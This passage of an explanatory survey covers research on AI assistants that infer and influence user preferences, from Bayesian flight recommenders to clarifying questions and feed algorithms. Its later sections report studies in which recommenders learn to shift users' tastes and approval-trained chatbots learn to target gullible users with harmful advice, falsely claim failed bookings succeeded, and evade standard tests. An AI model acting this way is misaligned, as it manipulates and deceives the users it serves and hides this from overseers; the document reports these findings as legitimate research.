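One broken block can be enough to change what the assistant should do. Suppose Ruth is the builder, and the assistant assigns a 70% probability to her wanting walls four blocks high and 30% to three. If she wants four, she would break a top block by mistake 1% of the time. If she wants three, she would break one 20% of the time. When she breaks one, the probability that she wants three rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.007), or about 90%. Breaking another top block would have lost 0.4 points on average before her correction, but now gains 0.8. The network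 doesn't perform this calculation explicitly, but it was trained on many houses and has presumably learned that the top of a wall is usually level.

This assistant acts on its best guess and relies on Ruth to correct it, whereas the deferring machine in the off-switch game waits for permission. Acting first suits Minecraft, where removing a wrong block takes one action, but it would suit booking a non-refundable weekend trip much less well.

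The blueprint also stays fixed throughout the session. If Ruth saw the walls going up and decided she wanted a lower house, the training reward would still count the original height as correct. The assistant might well help her lower the walls, but it would treat her change of mind as evidence about a plan she had from the start. Its training gives it no practice in recognising when older evidence is out of date. The assistant also can't gain by changing what Ruth wants, because nothing it does can alter the blueprint. The experiment therefore doesn't test how such an assistant would treat a user whose preferences it could influence.

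### From building blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how to train language models in the same way. Chat messages would replace moves, and a written task description would replace the blueprint. One language model would play a user who knows the task, while the assistant would see only the conversation. At the end, another model would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, a set of tests could serve as the goal.

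They expect that an assistant with several turns to find out what the user wants would have a reason to ask questions. It would also have less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user would not fool a judge who knows the task. If some of the tests were hidden from the user, the assistant would gain by fixing bugs she had not noticed.

Shortly before the sketch, *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) described a similar exercise in programming. An assistant was given a rough description of a function to write and up to ten rounds of conversation with a simulated human who could see a finished version. The assistant succeeded only if its code passed ten hidden tests. Training raised its success rate from 22% to 40%. As in Minecraft, using the hidden goal during training helped. A second model that could see the finished code scored each of the assistant's turns, and without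 that access the success rate reached only 31%.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to decide when to ask a clarifying question. A simulated user asks something ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, with either the men's or the women's team in mind. The assistant can ask which team the user means, guess, or answer for both. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, minus a penalty for each question and each word. If both meanings are equally likely and a wrong guess scores nothing, a clear reply raises the expected accuracy from 50 to 100, so asking increases the expected reward when the penalty for a question is below 50. After training, the assistant adapted to penalties it had not been trained on, while models that were only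 given the penalties in their instructions did not adapt reliably.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full sketch. Its simulated users have intentions drawn from real conversations, and the judges see these intentions but the assistant does not. The researchers trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

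Training the assistant with a language model that only role-played the user raised its score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the model playing the user had been trained on real people's messages, people preferred the resulting assistant 58% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user improved the assistant only if that model had been trained on real messages.

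Training with an unrealistic simulated user can also give an assistant bad habits. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a 2026 paper, describes a simulated user so cooperative that it revealed another part of its hidden goal whenever the assistant asked if it had anything to add. The assistant learned to repeat this question instead of working out what it needed to know, so the researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user. None of these experiments measured whether the training makes an assistant less deceptive, which also depends on having a judge that the assistant cannot fool.

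Developers can train an assistant on real users instead of simulated ones. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero design and retrains on recordings of its players. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a similar assistant for programming exercises, which learns from the lines that its user keeps or deletes. Gensyn, which runs a network for training AI models, gives no measurements of how well either assistant works.

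*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming assistant that does not infer the user's goal. It learns to complete code only while the continuation is predictable to a language model, then stop so that the programmer makes the next real decision. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. It needs neither a simulated user nor a fixed goal, but it still relies on a model of what people usually write, so the predictable continuation may be wrong for a programmer with unusual aims.

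## Language models that infer a traveller's preferences from past choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's guesses about a traveller's preferences with the best possible guesses. Researchers can calculate the best guesses exactly because the traveller chooses between only a few flights. Nobody can calculate exactly what a Minecraft assistant should conclude from each block its partner places, because there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

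Their simulated traveller picks one of three flights in each of five rounds. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. For each feature, the traveller has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 624 possible travellers, excluding the one with no preferences at all. A language model acts as the booking assistant. In each round it recommends a flight and then learns which one the traveller chose, but it never sees the preferences and can't ask about them. After each round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

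### Two rounds of Bayes' rule

Qiu and colleagues compared the language models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely, then calculates their exact new probabilities after each choice. The same calculation works with two possibilities. Suppose Ruth cares mainly about either price or stops, and the assistant initially gives each a 50% probability.

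| Round | Flights on offer | Ruth's choice | Chance of this choice if price matters most | Chance if stops matter most | Posterior: price | Posterior: stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 with two stops, $210 with one, $480 nonstop | $210 with one stop | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | $150 with one stop, $190 with two, $280 nonstop | $280 nonstop | 10% | 60% | 10% | 90% |

The posterior from round 1 becomes the prior for round 2, where 0.4 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.6 rescale to 10% and 90%. Ruth's first choice was a compromise, so it revealed little. The order of her two choices doesn't affect the result, because the calculation multiplies the same numbers either way.

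The assistant still has to turn these probabilities into a recommendation. Suppose Ruth's next choice is between an expensive nonstop flight and a cheap flight with one stop. If stops matter most to her, the nonstop flight is worth 9 points and the cheap one 5. If price matters most, they are worth 2 and 8. The nonstop flight is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points on average and the cheap one 5.3, so the assistant recommends the nonstop flight. It would recommend the same flight at any probability above 60% that stops matter most, so a good recommendation is only weak evidence that the assistant's probabilities are right.

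### Learning from educated guesses

The Bayesian Assistant picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, stayed at 37%, and 30 rounds did not help. The best of the eight untrained models reached 58% after five rounds. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in a later summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

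Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. One version of each model imitated an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the traveller would choose. The other imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The researchers trained both versions only on flights, but also tested them on hotels and real products from an online shop. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds was:

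| Training | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Imitating the oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Imitating the Bayesian Assistant | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Language models trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses did better than those trained to imitate an oracle's perfect answers. In the first round, the oracle uses knowledge that no real assistant could have, while the Bayesian Assistant recommends only what the evidence supports. The Bayesian Assistant's mistakes alone don't explain the advantage, because when the researchers replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, the model trained on them reached only 45% accuracy.

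The researchers also asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. Their choices did not always match what they had said, and every assistant, including the Bayesian one, was less accurate with them than with simulated travellers. Untrained models did well from the start because many people do like cheap flights, but these models learned nothing about individual users. The models that had imitated the Bayesian Assistant outperformed it with these users, which can happen because its exact calculation gives the best answer only if its assumptions about how people choose are correct.

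### Separating beliefs from recommendations

A model can recommend the wrong flight because its beliefs about the traveller (the probabilities it gives to her possible preferences) are wrong, or because it fails to use correct beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, an October 2026 follow-up, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues separately examined the flights the Gemma models recommended, the probabilities the models gave to recommending each of the three flights, and the models' beliefs. They estimated the beliefs with probes, simple statistical tools that read information from a model's internal activity.

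The Bayes-trained model's recommendation matched the Bayesian Assistant's 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained model's matched it 69% of the time. When the Bayes-trained model's recommendation differed, it was usually the Bayesian Assistant's second choice. Its beliefs, as measured by the probes, were also closer to the correct ones.

To find out whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers inserted a different preference into each model's internal activity. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayes-trained model scored 77% on this test, while the oracle-trained model scored 52%, close to chance.

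The researchers then calculated the best recommendation directly from each model's beliefs. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose by only 2 percentage points for the Bayes-trained model, but by 9 for the oracle-trained one. The Bayes-trained model had been using nearly everything it had inferred, so its remaining errors came mostly from imperfect beliefs. The oracle-trained model had inferred more about the traveller than it used in its recommendations.

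### Do models follow Bayes' rule without this training?

The untrained models in the flight study are now old, and newer ones can reason at length before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how much this helps in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They gave models an invented world of eight protein types, with the exact chance of each experimental result for each type, and asked for updated probabilities after every experiment. Without reasoning, all five models tested strayed far from Bayes' rule, and by the end they gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. With reasoning switched on, three newer models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it had not run, but it matched the ideal reasoner once it could run code.

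Modern models can therefore do the arithmetic. An assistant booking Ruth's flights has a harder task, because nobody tells it how likely each kind of traveller is to make each choice. It may also help her across many separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent probabilities for related events when asked in different chats, but did so much less often within one chat. They recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs, which people can also inspect.

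Language models may also become worse at updating their beliefs during long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open-weight models in strategy games. In the simplest game, the model had to work out which of two fixed strategies its opponent was following. The researchers measured the correlation between changes in the model's internal beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule required. By round 10, this correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were changing their beliefs too little. A change in the opponent's strategy cannot explain the decline, because that strategy was fixed. The researchers took their measurements just before the models gave a one-letter answer, so the results do not show whether reasoning through the evidence first would prevent the decline.

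### Choosing the next question

An assistant that can ask questions does not have to wait for informative choices. One way to pick a question is by its expected information gain, meaning how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For a yes-or-no answer, H is 0 bits if the answer is certain and 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. The gain from a question is

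gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, once the preference is known)

Before Ruth has chosen any flights, the assistant might compare these questions:

| Question | Chance of "yes" if price matters most | Chance of "yes" if stops matter most | H(answer) | Average H once the preference is known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay extra to avoid a stop? | 10% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
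| Do you often fly for work? | 30% | 60% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Do you like window seats? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Ruth's answer about window seats is as unpredictable as her answer about paying extra, but it reveals nothing about whether she cares more about price or stops. A method that rated questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would rate the two equally.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply this idea to preferences described in ordinary language:

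1. The language model proposes a varied set of possible preferences.
2. It discards those that conflict with the answers so far.
3. It proposes several questions.
4. It estimates how a person with each remaining preference would answer each question, and calculates the gain.
5. It asks the question with the largest gain.

In the guessing game 20 Questions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask informative questions. With GPT-4o guessing animals, the rate rose from 45% to 93%, but it was only 25% when the researchers relied on the model's own beliefs without the filtering in step 2. The method also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users after five questions each, although plain prompting came closer to matching it there. The strict procedure may matter less for newer models, since Filbry and colleagues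 found that reasoning models could do comparably well at 20 Questions while updating their beliefs themselves.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Information gain ignores what the assistant will do with the answer. If one flight were both nonstop and the cheapest, asking Ruth whether she would pay to avoid a stop would still yield 0.53 bits, but she would want that flight either way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead have the assistant calculate how much a question improves the final decision:

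value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The assistant asks a question only if the question's expected value exceeds the burden on the user. With the two flights valued earlier, and before Ruth has made any choices, the assistant does best by booking the cheap flight, which is worth 6.5 points on average. Asking first whether she would pay extra raises the average to 8, so the question is worth 1.5 points. As in the off-switch game, asking is worth less once the assistant is more certain of her preferences. After Ruth's two choices, the same question adds only 0.18 points.

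Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and an adapted flight task with eight features. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It requires a figure for the user's burden, which the researchers chose themselves.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that accounts for possible later corrections when deciding whether to ask a question. When a simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no advantage. On household tasks without such corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

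Ordinary assistants do not weigh these factors reliably. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that standard reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. Instructions also change how models ask. *LHAW* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could consult a user during long tasks with missing information. Some instructions described the user as a busy executive whom the model should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, and others described the user as a supervisor. The model completed more of the work when the user was described as a supervisor, but each question helped less.

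### When a new choice contradicts the old ones

Suppose Ruth now books a $130 flight with two stops, a choice she would make 70% of the time if price mattered most and 10% of the time if stops did. The assistant's probabilities move from 10% for price and 90% for stops to 44% and 56%. It has gone from fairly sure to almost undecided, but there are at least three explanations for what happened:

- **Noise:** she was distracted and picked the wrong flight.
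- **A different context:** her employer paid for the earlier trips, and she is paying for this one.
- **A change of mind:** she used to care most about stops and now cares most about price.

The calculation allows for noise by giving someone who cares about stops a 10% chance of choosing this flight. It could handle context if the list of possible preferences included "nonstop when my employer pays, cheap when I pay". But it cannot represent a change of mind, because it treats all three bookings as evidence about one lasting preference, regardless of their order. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the Bayes-trained model was equally accurate when they shuffled the earlier rounds. Ignoring order is correct only if the traveller's preferences are fixed. The filter in BED-LLM would similarly discard Ruth's new preference because it conflicts with her old answers.

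The assistant could instead assume, say, a 20% chance that Ruth's main concern has changed since her last booking. Her choice of the same cheap flight would then raise the probability that price is her main concern to 71% instead of 44%. This helps the assistant adapt faster if she has changed her mind, but leads to a bigger mistake if she only clicked the wrong flight. The assistant can't tell from her choices so far which assumption is better.

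Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for real changes in a setting with more at stake. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The researchers analysed 404 of the 1,410 participants, those who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session.

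On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved difficult trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, although this relationship was weak. Splitting people at the median on both measures gave four groups:

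| | Model of the person's choices stayed similar | Model changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers mostly consistent** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Answers less consistent** | 55 people | 153 people |

These changes made people harder to predict. An AI model trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training.

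The two groups with mostly consistent answers relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, which an AI system should ignore, or people settling on a considered view, which it should follow. Some participants may not yet have formed a stable preference. Even with up to 300 choices from one person, the researchers could not tell these explanations apart. The study covered only days or weeks and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so it does not show how often people change their minds about flights, or over several years.

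Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need people's reasons as well as their choices. An assistant could ask Ruth why she booked the flight with two stops. If she says she clicked the wrong one, her earlier choices are still a good guide. If she is paying for this trip herself, they are still a good guide to the trips her employer pays for. If she says she no longer minds changing planes, the assistant should give those choices less weight, though how her preference changed can also affect whether the assistant should follow it.

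## Recommenders that gain by changing their users

The simulated flight assistants could misread a traveller, but nothing they recommended changed what she wanted. A video feed that Ruth opens every day may well change what she likes. If it does, a system trained to maximise her engagement over time can raise its score either by finding more of what she already likes or by shifting her tastes towards things that are easier to supply. The second can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever leads to more clicks.

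Russell argues that predictable users can also raise a system's score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that users as a group can become more predictable either because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave. When inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away from a news site, its predictions about the remaining readers may improve even though nobody's preferences have changed.

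A recommender can gain by changing its users' preferences without having any concept of a preference. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trace the causal path from a recommendation to a user's interests, and from those interests to her later clicks, which are the reward. They imagine two students who click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because his friends are in the photos and the other because she cares about politics. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but the second student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her interest affects the reward whether or not the system represents it, so trial and error can find recommendations that increase the reward by changing her interest.

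Kasirzadeh and Evans also define when a trained system exploits this path. They compare its recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two ever differ, the system counts as exploiting the path.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, measure influence against how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes those preferences develop differently. The definition includes side effects, so the system need not be trying to change the person.

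In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such content and rates the first push at −100. But the push turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one at +100. Carroll and colleagues describe a second story with identical mathematics, in which leaving the person alone is worth 10 points a step. With that figure, the totals are:

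| Steps the system plans for | Push at every step | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The second push recovers the loss from the first, and from the third step onward pushing is the better policy. The system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do much the same, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

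The original Bob would not want the videos even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but the changed Bob would want them even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best by both standards, and the objective favours whichever Bob produces more points.

The higher total means Bob is better off only if a point from him before the change is worth the same as a point from him afterward, which philosophers and economists dispute. Rating the first push much lower, as Bob might if he hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, would only delay the problem. Even with a rating of −1,000, pushing would give a higher total from the thirteenth step. To prevent the problem entirely, Bob would have to lower his rating every time the system planned further ahead. As Carroll and colleagues note, the changed Bob could then raise his ratings, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings in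 response to each other forever.

An influence incentive isn't always bad. In the second story, the system is a personal trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, and once she has more energy, she is glad it did. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so we can't tell from them which changes are acceptable.

### Short and long planning horizons

A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps it considers. A short horizon looks safer in Bob's case, because a system that considers only the next step leaves him alone. But a longer horizon looks safer in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, because misleading headlines attract more clicks at first and later make users lose faith in the recommendations.

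Suppose an ordinary video earns 5 points of engagement from Ruth and a clickbait video earns 8, but after any clickbait she trusts the feed less and gives every later video only 2. A system that plans one step ahead shows the clickbait because 8 is more than 5. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 points, while showing only ordinary videos earns 50. A system that plans for all ten steps therefore shows ordinary videos for the first nine and clickbait on the last, when there is no later engagement to lose, for a total of 53. The long-planning system in Carroll and colleagues' version also shows clickbait only at the final step. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

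They identify three effects of a longer horizon:

- **More kinds of influence become possible.** A system can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if its training considers only five steps.
- **Influence has more time to pay off.** This is what happens with Bob.
- **Delayed harm starts to count.** This is what happens with clickbait, provided that the harm eventually reduces engagement.

They also prove that the second effect eventually outweighs the first in a simple class of cases, where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original set after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average from the changed person than from the unchanged one, a long enough horizon always produces an influence incentive. So neither a short horizon nor a long one removes every influence incentive, and the safest length depends on which kinds of influence are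 available.

Designers may also fail to keep a system short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which an agent either takes half a point now or gives it up to add a full point to its next reward. An agent trained to care only about its current reward should always take the half point, and agents trained with standard methods almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often gave up the half point. Copies that had given it up earlier were doing better when they were compared, so the selection favoured foresight. Q-learning, another common method, failed to keep agents short-sighted in three of five runs, even without this selection.

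### Early simulations of drifting users

Researchers had been simulating these feedback loops for several years before Carroll and colleagues' analysis. For *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues gave a simulated user an interest score for each item. She clicks on an item half the time at a score of 0 and 73% of the time at a score of 1. For many items, a click raises her interest slightly and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. Her interest in an item with a score of 1 therefore rises more often than it falls, and each rise makes the next click more likely. Her interest in an item that starts below 0 tends to fall in the same way.

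Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. A user's interests became extreme fastest when the recommender always showed the items whose appeal grew most quickly, which was also the best way to collect clicks in the long run. The next fastest was a recommender that had exact information about her current interests and showed her favourites without planning ahead. Two systems that had to learn her interests by experimenting were slower. Even random recommendations eventually made her interests extreme, so a system can change its users without having any incentive to. The researchers suggested continually adding new items so that no single item has to appear too often.

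Krueger and colleagues' news recommender could gain by changing its users. Showing a topic at the top of the page increased users' interest in it, and people who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. When the researchers added population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. This faster change appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate. Moving copies of the recommender between different groups of users, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, did not work well, although the same method had worked in the small game.

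Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to give up clicks early on to get more later. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. One strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the rest. Showing her only left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks if her tastes stayed the same. If seeing ten right-wing posts first were enough to raise her click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the recommender would get one click from those ten and 15 from the remaining 20 left-wing posts, for a total of 16.

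The trained system found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their politics and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts. It then benefited from their stronger reaction. It exploited its influence on every user except the centrist.

All three simulations assume that recommendations change people, so they can show which systems would take advantage of such an effect, but not how large the effect really is. They also assume that users do nothing to protect themselves. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model a user who clicks less whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. Her click rate might fall from 80% of recommendations to 40% and then 20%. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original view, she eventually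 stops clicking, and her opinion drifts less than if she had kept clicking at the same rate.

With this protection, she misses out on the content she skips, and recommendations can still reach her through friends who click on them. Under the rule, she also resists every large departure from her first opinion, so she would stop reading even if the articles were correcting a mistake.

### Chatbots trained on approval

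*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to exploit their users when trained on approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained Llama on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

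In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. When all of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to do so within a few rounds. When only 2% of users did, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible.

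Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so this chatbot had no opportunity to change anyone's preferences. It learned which users it could please with harmful advice. In a different setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and their later ratings depended on what they decided. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Their behaviour changed, but their preferences may not have, because the change could have come entirely from what they believed about the risks.

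The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when three quarters of the training data was safety data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but it backfired in a booking task. The chatbot trained without this filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, whereas the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained chatbots and the original model, and they showed none at all for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

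The researchers found no significant increase in harm when the chatbots planned over as many as ten steps rather than one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence of what a better long-term planner would do. The basic finding also held for Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments used only simulated users, whose ratings were not meant to represent those of typical users.

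### What happens to real users

Evidence from real people needs some care, because a system can change someone's behaviour, or her beliefs and the derived preferences that depend on them, without changing her basic preferences. A feed that gets Ruth to watch more medical videos has changed her behaviour, but it may not have changed anything she values for itself.

Field experiments have found small effects on feelings and opinions. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms came to feel warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more came to feel colder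 by about the same amount.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users to either X's own algorithmic feed or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched away from it showed no comparable change, and neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched ranking off, found no political effects.

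These experiments show that the order of a feed can change people's opinions, but not that it changed anyone's basic preferences. New information or a different sense of which issues matter could explain the results. The experiments also do not test for an influence incentive, since a ranking that promotes whatever gets clicks could change people's opinions without gaining anything from the change.

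In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A conversation could distort value judgments if the user handed moral questions over to the assistant. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and the assistant gave a definite verdict without asking what they valued. Users rarely disagreed with the verdict.

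Severe cases were uncommon. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the rates for value judgments and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the assistant had written:

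| What was distorted | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% |
| Actions | 0.018% |
| Value judgments | None found |

The count of zero for distorted value judgments is weak evidence of safety. The method could detect a distorted judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and a user whose values had shifted would have little reason to complain. But a user can accept a verdict about a partner without acquiring new values. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether anyone's preferences changed over time.

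In their separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a value judgment or action had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average. An assistant trained directly on these ratings could therefore gain by confirming users' mistaken beliefs, as long as the users never found out.

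Developers don't usually train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that would take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its choices contained about as many such replies as a random selection would have, so it neither rewarded nor discouraged them.

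## A recommender penalised for shifting its users' preferences

If a company releases a recommender to learn how it changes people, it finds out only after they have changed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made the first full proposal to predict these changes before release and penalise the recommender for them during training. The paper, co-written with Russell and Hadfield-Menell, came two years before Carroll's analysis of Bob and the conspiracy videos.

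### Forecasting how preferences will move

The method starts from records that a platform already keeps, namely the lists of items it showed each user and the item she picked from each list. The records don't contain her preferences, so a neural network has to infer them:

1. The network reads the user's history and assigns probabilities to her possible preferences at the next step.
2. A fixed choice rule combines these preferences with the next list to give the probability that she picks each item.
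3. Training adjusts the network so that it gives higher probabilities to the items users really picked.

Designers can then test a new recommender on simulated users. The recommender shows a list, the network predicts a likely choice, and that choice is added to the user's history before the next list appears. Many runs together show how a group's preferences would probably develop.

The penalty also requires an estimate of what a particular user would want by now if she had received different recommendations from the start. A second network estimates her initial preferences from her later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed under the other recommender. This was the hardest estimation task, and the results were somewhat less accurate than for the others.

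### Scoring each choice three times

The method scores each item a user picks by her preferences at that moment, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the last two "safe shifts", meaning ways her preferences could develop without raising particular concern.

The recommender learns to maximise the sum, over all steps *t*, of

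E[*r*(*u*ₜ, *x*ₜ) + ν₁ × *r*(*u*₀, *x*ₜ) + ν₂ × *r*(*u*ₜ\*, *x*ₜ)]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks, and *r* measures how well it suits a given set of preferences. Her current preferences are *u*ₜ, her initial ones are *u*₀, and *u*ₜ\* are those she would have had if recommendations had been random rather than selected by the recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the two safe shifts count. In words, the items she picks should suit all three sets of preferences.

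The formula comes from a penalty, although it contains no minus sign. For each safe shift, the penalty is the gap between how well an item suits the user's current preferences and how well it suits the shifted ones. Subtracting a third of each gap from the current score leaves a third of each of the three scores, which is the same as weighting them equally, as the researchers did in their experiment. If they had subtracted half of each gap, the user's current preferences would have dropped out of the objective.

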